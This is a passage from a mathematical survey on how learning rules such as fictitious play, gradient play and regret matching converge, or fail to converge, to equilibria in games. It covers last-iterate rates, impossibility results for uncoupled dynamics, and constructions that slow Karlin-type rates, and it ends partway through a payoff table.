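Much more is known about convergence in finite zero-sum games. According to Fasoulakis and colleagues, the best known guarantee for current strategies that depends only on the number of actions is a duality gap of order 1/√t after t rounds. Some rules shrink the gap geometrically in any given game, like c^t for some c below 1, but c depends on the payoffs and may be very close to 1. Whether a geometric rate can depend only on the number of actions remains open.

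Fasoulakis and colleagues prove that an extragradient form of exponential weights converges at a geometric rate in games with a single equilibrium. The rule uses a large step size for the trial move and a small one for the real move. As the trial step grows, each player's trial strategy approaches a best reply to the opponent's current strategy. In their experiments, the rule matched the optimistic gradient method and sometimes beat it. However, they prove that it does not guarantee low regret, so it can converge against a copy of itself without protecting the player against other opponents.

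Regret matching, the kind of rule used in strong poker programs, can cycle forever even in a game with three actions per player. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, prove that one extragradient version converges to a single equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. In this version, each player's step size is one divided by the length of their vector of accumulated regrets. That length never falls, but Li and Huang show that it has a finite limit, so the step size settles at a positive value that nobody has to choose.

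Near a unique equilibrium, convergence is geometric if the limiting step size times the largest singular value of the relevant payoff matrix is below 1. The theorem does not guarantee that this condition holds. Li and Huang tested 216 random games and could determine the limit accurately in 184 of them, and all 184 met the condition.

### When players see only their own payoffs

These results assume that a player knows what each of its actions would have earned against the opponent's exact probabilities. In many situations, a player learns only the payoff of the action it took. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) shows that the players' current strategies then converge much more slowly than their average strategies.

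Their proof uses a game like matching pennies in which the first player wants to minimise its expected loss:

| | Opponent's action 1 | Opponent's action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | ⅔ − ε | ⅓ + ε |
| Action 2 | ⅓ | ⅔ |

At equilibrium, the opponent plays action 1 with probability ½ whatever ε is, but the first player plays it with probability 1/(2 − 6ε), so the first player has to find out what ε is. If the opponent plays action 1 with probability ½ + δ, a change in ε changes the first player's expected loss from action 1 by only 2δ times that amount. The first player therefore learns less about ε from its losses as the opponent gets closer to equilibrium, and learns nothing about it when δ = 0.

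The first player needs on the order of 1/(δε)² rounds to distinguish ε from −ε. If both players must be within about ε of equilibrium, then δ is also of order ε, and the first player needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds. The error after T rounds is therefore at least of order T^(−1/4).

The exact result depends on how one averages the duality gap over random outcomes. Fiegel and colleagues raise the gap to the p-th power, take the expected value, and then take the p-th root.

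| Measure of the gap | Fastest possible rate for current strategies | Extra rounds for a gap ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (ordinary average) | T^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as many |
| p = 2 (root mean square) and above | T^(−1/4) | 10,000 times as many |
| Averages of past strategies, any p | T^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |

For p between 0 and 2, the rate is T^(−1/(2+p)). Smaller values of p allow faster rates because they penalise rare large deviations less, and the players can use such deviations to learn.

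The limit applies if a player cannot observe its opponent's actions. A player that observes them could estimate each entry of the payoff table separately, and current strategies could then also approach equilibrium at a rate of about T^(−1/2).

Fiegel and colleagues also give rules that match the limit for p up to 2, apart from logarithmic factors. In one, the players alternate between exploring and playing their best current estimate. They must explore in the same rounds, so they share a random number at the start. Another rule uses entropy regularisation and achieves the T^(−1/4) rate without a shared number, but the players must know T in advance. Stronger regularisation (larger τ) makes the estimates more accurate, with an error of order 1/(τ√T), but shifts the resting point by order τ. The two errors balance when τ is of order T^(−1/4). Fiegel and colleagues also tried letting τ shrink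 during play so that the players would not need to know T, but could not prove that this version converges. Whether players can match the limit at every T without any synchronisation is still open.

*On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) shows that in two-action games with a mixed equilibrium, some low-regret rules cannot converge with probability one, even though they respond to the opponent's observed actions. A rule that reacts quickly enough to keep regret low also reacts to chance runs in the opponent's random choices.

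### Rules that ignore the other player's payoffs

The rules that converge in zero-sum games do not converge in all games. One reason is that players usually know their own payoffs but not those of others. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a rule uncoupled if each player adjusts based on everyone's current strategies and their own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. They ask whether a smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule in continuous time can always lead to the equilibrium in games that have only one, with small deviations dying out exponentially fast.

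Matching pennies shows why it cannot. Suppose a rule of this kind works in matching pennies and in all games with slightly different payoffs. If the mismatcher's payoffs change so that the equilibrium moves from (x, y) = (½, ½) to (0.51, ½), the matcher must be at rest at the new equilibrium. But the matcher's own payoffs have not changed, so it must also be at rest at that point in ordinary matching pennies. The same argument works for every x close to ½, so for all such x the matcher's velocity is zero when y = ½. The corresponding argument applies to the mismatcher.

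The matrix that describes motion near the equilibrium thus has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. Exponentially fast convergence is impossible because it requires all the eigenvalues to have negative real parts. For gradient play and the replicator dynamics, the diagonal entries are zero because payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities. Here they are zero because the rule must converge to the equilibrium of every nearby game, and this holds however the rule uses the payoffs.

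Hart and Mas-Colell's finite example is James Jordan's three-player matching pennies, in which each player has two actions. The three eigenvalues add up to zero, so apart from degenerate cases at least one has a positive real part, and play moves away from the equilibrium instead of circling it. They also give a two-player example in which each player chooses a point in a disk. Near the centre, each wants to be in the same direction as the other player but twice as far out. The only equilibrium, with both players at the centre, is pure, and any player who deviates from it alone loses. Even so, no uncoupled rule of this kind can guarantee convergence to it in all nearby games.

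The successful rules in this section and the previous one each break one of these conditions:

- The extragradient method uses the opponent's trial step, which depends on the opponent's payoffs.
- The optimistic method remembers the previous round, so current strategies alone do not determine its next step.
- The exact form of "win or learn fast" requires a player to know its own equilibrium strategy, which in matching pennies depends on the opponent's payoffs.
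- Forgetting is uncoupled, but usually brings play to rest somewhere other than the equilibrium.

Zero-sum games are an exception to the theorem because each player's payoffs determine the other's, so the mismatcher's stakes cannot change while the matcher's stay the same.

### Why mixed equilibria do not attract regularised leaders

In *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) obtain a more specific result for "follow the regularised leader", the family of learning rules that includes the replicator dynamics. The result covers finite games with any number of players, in continuous time and with full memory. It concerns which equilibria are asymptotically stable, meaning that players who start near the equilibrium stay near it and eventually converge to it.

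The argument from constant volume in score space extends to every game and every rule in the family, so no fully mixed equilibrium is asymptotically stable. The argument does not work directly if an equilibrium leaves some actions unused, because an action's probability approaches zero as its score falls behind without limit. Even a small region of strategies around such an equilibrium therefore corresponds to an infinite volume of scores.

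Flokas and colleagues therefore look only at the smaller game made up of the actions that the equilibrium uses. Under exponential weights in continuous time, an action that starts with probability zero stays at zero, so one can study the smaller game by itself. Under gradient play with accumulating scores, players who start near a stable equilibrium would drop the unused actions after a finite time. In both cases, the equilibrium is fully mixed in the smaller game, so it cannot be asymptotically stable.

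Except in degenerate games, this leaves only strict equilibria, where every player has a single best reply. Earlier work had shown that these are stable. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) finds the same division between strict and other equilibria when players have partial information, and shows that play converges to strict equilibria with a probability as close to one as desired.

For rules like exponential weights, Flokas and colleagues prove that any asymptotically stable set of strategies, such as a cycle with its surroundings, must include at least one combination in which every player plays a pure strategy. These rules can still converge to a mixed equilibrium from special starting points, such as equal starts in an anti-coordination game. The theorem does not apply to players who forget or forecast.

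### A game whose equilibria form a loop

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, allow players to know all the payoffs and use them in any way. Their only conditions are that the rule is deterministic, has no memory and moves nearby strategies to nearby strategies. It may work in continuous time or in steps. Their counterexample is a two-player game by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens:

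| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Action 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Action 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The equilibria form a closed loop through six pairs of actions:

1–1 → 3–1 → 3–2 → 2–2 → 2–3 → 1–3 → 1–1

Only one player's action changes at each step, and every mixture of the old and new actions is also an equilibrium. The arrows show the order of the loop, not the direction of play.

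A point is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. Milionis and colleagues prove that no learning rule makes the chain recurrent points of this game exactly its equilibria. If one did, the loop of equilibria would attract the whole strategy space. An attractor of a whole space must have the same kinds of holes as the space, as algebraic topology counts them, but the loop has a hole and the strategy space is solid.

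Milionis and colleagues summarise this by saying that some starting points never lead to an equilibrium, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. For example, suppose that players always move straight towards one chosen equilibrium on the loop, at a speed proportional to what they could gain by switching to best replies. The speed falls to zero at every equilibrium, so play from every starting point comes to rest at one. But small nudges can move play off the loop. It then crosses the interior to the chosen equilibrium, and further nudges can carry it back along the loop to where it started. The interior points on this route are chain recurrent but are not equilibria. The theorem therefore shows that convergence in this game cannot be robust to small nudges if every equilibrium is a rest point.

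The game is degenerate, and almost any small change to its payoffs breaks the loop into separate equilibria. For non-degenerate games, Milionis and colleagues prove that moving straight towards one equilibrium does satisfy their condition. But the players must first compute that equilibrium, and no efficient way to do this is known for general games. Milionis and colleagues conjecture that any rule satisfying the condition in all non-degenerate games has the same computational difficulty.

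The impossibility result also extends to approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than ε by deviating. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it holds for ε up to about 0.09, and for smaller ε it holds for a range of similar games, not just isolated cases. But it excludes only rules whose chain recurrent points include every approximate equilibrium. A rule that always reaches an exact equilibrium would not be one of these, because it moves away from other approximate equilibria.

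### What memory and random search can achieve

The optimistic rule's memory helps in matching pennies because it only has to offset a slow outward drift, proportional to η². In Shapley's game, players move away from the centre even in continuous time, and the drift per round is proportional to η. With η = 0.1, the fastest-growing deviations near the centre grow by about 5% per round if the payoffs are 2, 1 and 0, and by about 1.7% in the simpler version with payoffs of 1 and 0. These rates are nearly the same for ordinary, optimistic and extragradient exponential weights.

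Random search is more general. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, a later paper by Hart and Mas-Colell, shows that uncoupled players can find equilibria if they experiment at random and remember some of the past. If the game has a pure equilibrium, remembering two rounds is enough to reach one with probability 1. For example, a player can repeat its action if no player's action changed between the last two rounds and its own action was a best reply, and otherwise choose at random. Once all players have played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, no player changes its action again.

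Settling this way can take a long time. Suppose ten players have two actions each and the game has one pure equilibrium. If everyone chooses at random, they play that equilibrium in one round out of 1,024 on average, and twice in a row about once in a million attempts. Each additional player makes playing it twice in a row four times less likely.

In matching pennies this rule would search forever, because there is no pure equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues note that other random rules can converge almost surely to approximate equilibria, including mixed ones. Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 paper cites a procedure by Dean Foster and Peyton Young with a weaker guarantee. It stays close to equilibrium most of the time but leaves every neighbourhood of it infinitely often.

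## How does counting phases show how long learning takes?

When both players use fictitious play in a zero-sum game, Robinson's theorem guarantees that their average strategies approach equilibrium. To find out how fast, we can divide the history of play into phases in which the players repeat the same actions, then calculate how long each phase lasts and how much regret it adds. For rock-paper-scissors, this calculation takes only a few lines.

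### Rock-paper-scissors from an equal start

Suppose both players begin with rock and break ties the same way, so they always choose the same action. Each round then changes both players' scores as follows.

| Both play | Rock's score | Paper's score | Scissors' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Paper | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Scissors | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The players tie every round and earn nothing, so each player's regret is its highest score. The duality gap of the averages after t rounds is therefore twice the highest score divided by t, and the speed of learning depends on how fast the highest score grows.

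The highest score can rise only when the players switch moves. During a phase of rock, both players repeat rock because it has the highest score, but rock earns 0 against rock, so that score stays the same. Paper's score climbs by 1 each round until it catches up and the players switch.

Each rise is at most 1, because paper's score is no higher than rock's until the last round of the phase, and that round adds only 1 to paper's score.

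Phases also get longer as the highest score rises. The three scores always add up to zero, because each round adds 0, +1 and −1. When rock takes over from scissors with a score of M, scissors' score is M or M − 1, so paper's score must be close to −2M. Paper then needs about 3M rounds to catch up.

Raising the highest score from M to M + 1 takes at least 3M rounds, so reaching M takes at least

1 + 3(1 + 2 + … + (M − 1)) = 1 + 3M(M − 1)/2

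rounds, or roughly 1.5M². After t rounds the highest score is therefore at most about 0.82√t, and the gap at most about 1.63/√t. In terms of phases, K phases raise the highest score to K at most, and if it rises at regular intervals they take a number of rounds proportional to K². A switch without a rise only lets time pass, which makes the gap smaller.

*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact course of play when the players break ties by preferring rock to paper and paper to scissors.

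| Phase | Both play | Rounds | Total rounds | Final scores (rock, paper, scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | Paper | 3 | 4 | −3, 1, 2 |
| 3 | Scissors | 5 | 9 | 2, −4, 2 |
| 4 | Rock | 7 | 16 | 2, 3, −5 |
| 5 | Paper | 9 | 25 | −7, 3, 4 |
| 6 | Scissors | 11 | 36 | 4, −8, 4 |

The phases last 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 rounds and so on. The first K odd numbers add up to K², so K phases take exactly K² rounds. After k full laps, t is 9k² and the highest score is 2k. The gap is then

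2 × 2k/(9k²) = 4/(9k) = 4/(3√t)

After ten laps, for example, the players have played rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times, and the gap is 0.044. Shrinking the gap to 0.01 takes about 17,800 rounds, and making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many.

This calculation applies only to the time averages, and current play never gets closer to equilibrium. In every round, either player could gain 1 by switching to the action that beats the other's, so the duality gap of the current strategies stays at 2, the largest value possible. The players cycle forever, but more and more slowly. Around round 17,800, they repeat each action about 267 times before switching.

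The averages converge because each phase is only two rounds longer than the one before. After t rounds, the latest phase makes up about 2/√t of the record, which shrinks to zero as t grows. In Shapley's game, phases grow by a constant factor, so the latest one always makes up a large share of the record.

### The effect of tie-breaking

In Wang's example, the highest score rises at only two of every three switches. When paper draws level with rock, the players stay with rock for one more round, and paper overshoots by 1. The same happens when scissors draws level with paper. But when rock draws level with scissors, the players switch to rock at once, so rock does not overshoot.

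Other tie-breaking rules give different amounts of overshoot.

| In a tie, the players choose | Rounds in successive phases | Highest score after K phases | Gap after t rounds | Rounds to reach a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the action already in use | 1, 3, 6, 9, 12, … | K | about 1.63/√t | about 26,700 |
| rock before paper before scissors | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, … | about 2K/3 | about 1.33/√t | about 17,800 |
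| the next action in the cycle | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, … | 1 | 2/t | 200 |

The rule in the top row is the slowest possible, because the highest score rises at every switch. Under the rule in the bottom row, the highest score never rises after the first round. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that regret stays constant under this second rule if all stakes are equal and both players begin with the same single action. Equal stakes keep the scores at whole numbers, so the next action's score always ties the highest score before it can pass it. With stakes such as 1, √2 and π, exact ties may never occur after the start, and a tie-breaking rule cannot stop the next action's score from passing the highest score.

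### More actions and unequal stakes

The main theorem of Lazarsfeld and colleagues covers a larger family of games. The actions form a circle, and each one beats the action before it, loses to the action after it and ties with the rest. There can be three or more actions, and each winning pair can have its own stake. From any equal start, total regret under fictitious play grows no faster than √T, so the gap of the averages shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √T. This holds for every tie-breaking rule, even if an adversary breaks the ties each round to slow learning.

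They first show that once the highest score has risen above its initial value, play goes round the circle in a fixed order forever. Each rise in the highest score is at most the largest stake.

Showing that phases lengthen takes a new argument when there are more than three actions, because the scores of several other actions can stay unchanged while one is in use. Only two scores change: the action that beats the current one gains, and the action that the current one beats loses. Each action's score therefore falls in one phase of each lap and rises in another. Before an action can take over again, its score must regain everything it lost in its last fall, plus whatever the highest score has gained since that fall began. With equal stakes, each phase is therefore longer than an earlier one by at least the rise in the highest score between them, so phase lengths grow with the highest score,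 as they do with three actions.

If there are four actions with equal stakes, and players keep their current action when scores tie, the phases last 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 rounds and so on. Each new phase lasts twice as many rounds as the highest score, and the gap is about 2/√t. In this game, a strategy is an equilibrium strategy if it plays actions 1 and 3 equally often and actions 2 and 4 equally often. The theorem guarantees that the gap shrinks, but it does not determine which of these strategies the averages approach.

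Part of the argument extends from rock-paper-scissors to any exchange-symmetric zero-sum game, where an action earns 0 against itself. If the players start alike, the highest score can therefore rise only at a switch, and by no more than the largest payoff. But whether phases lengthen in proportion to the highest score depends on the game. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at a rate of 1/√t in every zero-sum game. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) lists the weighted rock-paper-scissors games among the classes where researchers have confirmed this.

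Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, proved an earlier bound that does not require an equal start. In the games they studied, both players pick a number, and one pays the other only if the numbers match, by an amount that can depend on the number. If each player breaks ties in a fixed order, phases in which the players choose the same number alternate with phases in which they choose different ones. Over one such pair of phases, the gap multiplied by t rises by at most a constant, and the pair lasts at least as many rounds as the value of that product when the pair began. The same counting then gives a gap of order 1/√t, with a constant that depends on the largest payoff but not on how many numbers there are.

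Abernethy and colleagues also prove that when every match pays 1 and the players begin with single actions, the gap is at least of order 1/(n√t), where n is the number of numbers to choose from. The gap therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√t in this case, although the dependence on n may not be exact.

### Gradient play with constant steps

Counting phases also works for gradient play, in the version where scores keep growing after a strategy reaches the edge. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) proved that in two-action zero-sum games with a single, fully mixed equilibrium, regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T for every constant step size. The best earlier bound was proportional to T, which is useless because even a player who learns nothing meets it.

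The proof relies on the outward spiral, which keeps the current strategies from settling. After a finite number of rounds, at least one player is always using a single action, and play spends more and more of its time at the corners of the square, where both players use a single action. At a corner the strategies stay fixed, so the scores move in a straight line and the energy (the quantity G from the earlier sections) does not change. The energy can rise only while play crosses from one corner to the next. Each crossing takes a limited number of rounds and adds a limited amount of energy, but the time spent at each corner is proportional to the current energy. So K crossings again take a number of rounds proportional to K².

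Their example of the slowest case is matching pennies with η = 1, where both players start with heads one point ahead in their scores. Following the rule by hand gives these phases:

| Matcher, mismatcher | First lap | Second lap | Third lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1 round | 5 rounds | 9 rounds |
| Heads, tails | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Tails, tails | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Tails, heads | 4 | 8 | 12 |

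After K phases, K(K + 1)/2 rounds have passed and total regret is about K. Dividing regret by rounds shows that the gap of the averages after t rounds is about 1.4/√t. Bailey and Piliouras conclude that no general regret bound better than √T is possible for this rule. Their result also means that the averages converge to the equilibrium itself, not just to within a distance of order η.

The √T bound of Lazarsfeld and colleagues for gradient play from equal starts in rock-paper-scissors also covers the larger games above. Their proof requires a large constant step size η to keep the phases regular. Under gradient play, a player plays a single action when that action's score leads every other score by more than 1/η. During a switch, the player mixes the current and next actions while their scores are within 1/η of each other, so the next action must gain 2/η to cross this band. If η is greater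 than 2 divided by the smallest stake, the next action gains more than 2/η in a single round, and the player mixes for at most one round. Apart from these rounds of mixing, gradient play then behaves like fictitious play, and the phases have the same order and similar lengths.

The step size η must also be large enough to move the players from their starting strategy to a single action in the first update. For example, if both players start standard rock-paper-scissors at 0.3 rock, 0.4 paper and 0.3 scissors, rock earns −0.1, paper 0 and scissors 0.1. The closest two payoffs differ by 0.1, so the proof requires η above 1/0.1 = 10. The theorem excludes starting strategies against which two actions earn the same payoff, because no step size would then meet the condition.

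With smaller constant steps, play still ends up on the boundary, but it may move between several edges and faces in an irregular order. Lazarsfeld and colleagues show this in a simulation of the four-action game with η = 0.3. The irregular order makes it harder to bound how often the energy rises, and they leave open whether regret stays of order √T for every constant step size.

Very small steps give no better regret bound than large constant ones, because regret is roughly twice the energy divided by the step size η. If η is 1/√T and play stays away from the boundary, the energy stays below a constant, but dividing by η gives a regret bound of order √T. With large constant steps, the energy grows like √T, and dividing by η leaves the bound at that order. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 and 5,000 rounds, η = 10 led to lower regret than steps of 1/√T or 1/√t.

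These bounds apply only when both players follow the same rule. Like fictitious play, gradient play with constant steps can have regret proportional to T against an opponent who exploits it.

### Continuous time removes the overshoot

In continuous-time fictitious play, the players switch exactly when two scores are level, so the highest score does not jump. From an equal start in rock-paper-scissors, the highest score stays constant and the gap falls in proportion to 1/t. If both players have played rock up to t = 1, the gap is 2/t from then on and reaches 0.01 at t = 200, as it does in discrete time when ties go to the next action.

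The argument extends to all two-player zero-sum games. While the players' actions stay the same, one player's highest score grows at the rate of its current payoff, and the other's grows at the rate of the opposite payoff. The sum of the two highest scores therefore stays constant, and dividing it by t gives the gap. Harris (1998) established the 1/t rate in *On the Rate of Convergence of Continuous-Time Fictitious Play*. *A Counter-Example to Karlin’s Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, by Daskalakis and Pan, compares it with Karlin's slower conjectured rate for discrete play. In *Fictitious Play in Networks*, Ewerhart and Valkanova (2016) found the same rate, regardless of network size, for networks of two-player games in which payoffs sum to zero across the whole network.

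The discrete version is usually slower, although Markakis and Santorinaios report that Harris thought it would be equally fast. As the rock-paper-scissors example shows, it is slower because each overshoot at a switch undoes part of the progress made within a phase, when the highest score is constant and the gap falls in proportion to 1/t.

Markakis and Santorinaios recover the 1/t rate in discrete time by changing the weight on the latest best reply. Instead of the usual 1/(t + 1), they use the weight that minimizes the duality gap.

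Without a further rule, the method can get stuck. If both players start rock-paper-scissors at rock, the best weight for paper is ⅔, which leaves them at ⅓ rock and ⅔ paper. Paper and scissors are now equally good replies. If the tie goes to paper, any further move towards paper widens the gap, so the best weight is zero and the players stop moving. In Markakis and Santorinaios's first experiment, rounding errors happened to break such ties, so the players could keep moving. Their final method avoids getting stuck by requiring a small minimum weight, and they prove that its gap then falls in proportion to 1/t, with a constant that depends on the game. Both players have to use the same weight, and choosing it requires knowing both of their strategies, so the method is better suited to computing an equilibrium than to describing two players who learn separately.

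## How slow can the approach to equilibrium be?

In rock-paper-scissors, players who use fictitious play need about a hundred times as many rounds to make the duality gap of their averages ten times smaller. Robinson's theorem allows much slower convergence in other zero-sum games. Since 2014 researchers have constructed games where convergence is slower than in rock-paper-scissors, and in November 2026 they proved that no single negative power of t, the number of rounds, bounds the gap in all zero-sum games.

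### Robinson's rate and Karlin's conjecture

Robinson's proof is an induction that removes one action of one player at a time. It does not state a rate, but Daskalakis and Pan explain that unravelling the induction gives one. If the players have m and n actions, the gap after t rounds is at most a constant times

t^(−1/(m+n−2))

Each extra action weakens the guarantee. The exponent is ½ when each player has two actions, ¼ when each has three and 1/18 when each has ten. Making the gap ten times smaller could therefore take 100, 10,000 or 10¹⁸ times as many rounds, respectively.

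In 1959 Karlin conjectured that the rate is 1/√t for any number of actions, with only the constant depending on the game. This was reasonable to believe because low-regret rules typically achieve this rate, continuous-time fictitious play is even faster, and simulations kept showing 1/√t. Daskalakis and Pan separate two forms of the conjecture. The strong form allows players to break ties differently each time, even in the way that slows learning most. The weak form covers only players who break ties by a fixed order or at random.

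### Slow runs nested inside slower ones

Daskalakis and Pan disproved the strong form with the identity game. Two players each pick a number from 1 to n, and the mismatcher pays the matcher 1 if the numbers are the same. Under fictitious play, the matcher picks the number that the mismatcher has picked most often, and the mismatcher picks the number that the matcher has picked least often. The gap after t rounds is g/t, where g is the number of times the mismatcher has picked its most common number minus the number of times the matcher has picked its least common one.

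With two numbers, suitable tie-breaking makes g grow like √t. With three numbers, Daskalakis and Pan's construction alternates between two kinds of phase, and the table follows it from round 3.

| After round | Matcher's counts of 1, 2, 3 | Mismatcher's counts of 1, 2, 3 | g | Phase just completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | start |
| 6 | 1, 1, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | levelling |
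| 12 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 6, 2 | 2 | two-number game on 1 and 2 |
| 18 | 4, 10, 4 | 6, 6, 6 | 2 | levelling |
| 30 | 10, 10, 10 | 15, 6, 9 | 5 | two-number game on 1 and 3 |
| 45 | 25, 10, 10 | 15, 15, 15 | 5 | levelling |
| 75 | 25, 25, 25 | 15, 35, 25 | 10 | two-number game on 2 and 3 |

In a levelling phase, the matcher repeats one number while the mismatcher brings the other two up to the same count. This takes 3g rounds and leaves g unchanged. The matcher has now played the repeated number too often for the mismatcher to pick it, so both players use only the other two. They play a slow run of the two-number game for 6g rounds, until the matcher's counts are level again.

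Each pair of phases lasts 9g rounds but increases g by only about √g, so doubling g takes on the order of √g pairs, or g^(3/2) rounds. After t rounds, g has therefore grown like t^(2/3), and the gap has shrunk like t^(−1/3). Placing slow runs of the three-number game inside a four-number game makes the gap shrink like t^(−1/4), and with n numbers it shrinks like t^(−1/n).

The construction needs an adversary to break the ties. In rounds 4 to 6, numbers 1 and 2 are equally good for the mismatcher, who has to pick 1 twice and then 2. A mismatcher who always broke ties in favor of 1 would pick it a third time, and the matcher would switch to 1 before the counts were level.

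If the players break ties by a fixed order of preference, the slow runs do not occur. Abernethy and colleagues proved a 1/√t bound for diagonal games, where only matching numbers lead to a payment, and these include the identity game. Their bound was the first improvement on Robinson's rate for games with three or more actions each. They thought the weak form of the conjecture was probably true. Daskalakis and Pan had also simulated random tie-breaking, in the identity game and in games with random payoffs, and found a rate of about 1/√t.

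### Three coupled copies of rock-paper-scissors

Wang disproved the weak form in 2025 with a ten-action game in which no ties occur after the first round. Nine of the actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors. The players use the tenth only in round 1, to give the other nine suitable starting scores. The game is exchange-symmetric and both players start alike, so the gap is again twice the highest score divided by t.

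Small payoffs link the copies. While the players use copy 1, every score in copy 2 rises and every score in copy 3 falls. Play moves to copy 2 when the highest score in copy 2 exceeds the highest score in copy 1. It later moves to copy 3, and then back to copy 1.

In the k-th phase, the players make the same moves in the current copy as they would in ordinary rock-paper-scissors from about round 36k² to about round 144k². This takes about 108k² rounds and raises the highest score by about 4k. If they continued with this copy, the runs would keep getting longer and the highest score would rise more and more slowly. But while they use the other two copies, the linking payoffs move this copy's scores back to the pattern of an earlier round. When the players return to it, play restarts from about round 36(k + 3)², with shorter runs.

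Adding up the phases gives about 36K³ rounds and a highest score of about 2K² after K phases. The gap is then about

2 × 2K²/(36K³) = 1/(9K)

which shrinks like t^(−1/3). After 36 million rounds, the highest score is about 20,000, compared with 4,000 in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. A gap ten times smaller takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

For this to work, the payoffs that link the copies must restore each copy's scores exactly and switch play between copies at the right moment in every phase. Wang reduced these requirements to a matrix equation and a few inequalities, then found a solution by brute-force search.

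### A slower clock for every k

*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) proved that fictitious play can converge at a rate of t^(−1/k) for every integer k ≥ 2. As in Wang's game, both players make a prescribed first move, and each has a single best reply in every later round.

The proof builds what they call a clock of order k. Its q-th phase lasts on the order of q^(k−1) rounds, and the highest score during that phase is also of order q^(k−1). The time elapsed by the end of phase q is the sum of the phase lengths,

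1^(k−1) + 2^(k−1) + … + q^(k−1)

which grows like q^k. Dividing the score by the time gives a gap of order 1/q, or t^(−1/k).

Rock-paper-scissors is a clock of order 2. In the paper's version, the q-th phase is a full lap, with runs of 3q + 5, 3q + 6 and 3q + 7 rounds, and each lap raises the highest score by 1. In the clock of order 3, the players repeat many of these laps. Apart from a scale factor that keeps run lengths whole, its q-th phase consists of laps q to 2q − 1 of the old clock, followed by a reset. Phase 10, for example, contains laps 10 to 19, which take 1,485 rounds and raise the highest score by 10. The reset then returns the score differences to those at the start of lap 11, so phase 11 runs from lap 11 to lap 21 instead of starting at lap 20.

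In phase q, the laps and the reset each take on the order of q² rounds. The highest score rises by only about q, because it hardly changes during the reset. After q phases, the total time is of order q³ and the highest score is of order q², as a clock of order 3 requires.

All the payoffs are fixed in advance, so extra actions have to trigger and perform the reset. The score of an "endpoint" action stays just below the highest score until the last lap of the phase ends, then becomes the highest for one round. Playing the endpoint action gives the lead to a group of reset actions that lower the scores of all the older actions. Another group then raises those scores to the pattern needed for the next phase. The enlarged game also has regular phases, so the same step turns it into a clock of order 4, and so on.

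Going from order k to order k + 1 adds one endpoint action and two groups of k + 1 reset actions. Including the three original actions and one for the first move, the game of order k has (k + 1)² − 5 actions. At the rate t^(−1/k), reducing the gap by a factor of ten takes 10^k times as many rounds.

| k | Actions per player | Gap after t rounds | Extra rounds for a gap ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
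| 2 | 4 | t^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| 3 | 11 | t^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as many |
| 4 | 20 | t^(−1/4) | 10,000 times as many |
| 5 | 31 | t^(−1/5) | 100,000 times as many |
| 6 | 44 | t^(−1/6) | 1,000,000 times as many |

These action counts can be reduced. Abernethy and colleagues also give a game with the rate t^(−1/3) that has seven actions, three fewer than Wang's.

They developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini, and formalised the proof in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. The slow rates take a very long time to appear in these games. The first phase alone lasts about 10⁶⁷ rounds for k = 4 and 10¹⁷⁴² for k = 6, and some payoffs have hundreds of digits. To simulate the games exactly, they grouped long runs of rounds and checked that the same action stayed best throughout each run. For k = 4 they reached about 6 × 10⁸⁸ rounds, and the gap agreed with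 the predicted law to about one part in 60 billion.

Abernethy and colleagues leave open how slowly play without ties can converge for a given number of actions. With 20 actions per player, their game converges at the rate t^(−1/4), an adversary who breaks ties in the identity game can force t^(−1/20), and Robinson's bound is t^(−1/38). As the number of actions n grows, the exponent in their games shrinks like 1/√n, while the other two exponents shrink like 1/n. They ask whether the exponent can also shrink like 1/n in games without ties. They also leave open which features of a game guarantee Karlin's rate, which holds in diagonal games with fixed tie-breaking and in weighted rock-paper-scissors from an equal start.

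### A spiral of payoffs

Learning can be even slower when the players have no conflict at all. In a common-payoff game both players receive the same amount, and fictitious play always converges to an equilibrium. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, constructed common-payoff games in which this takes more than exponentially many rounds in the number of actions. Their example with six actions each is

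| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
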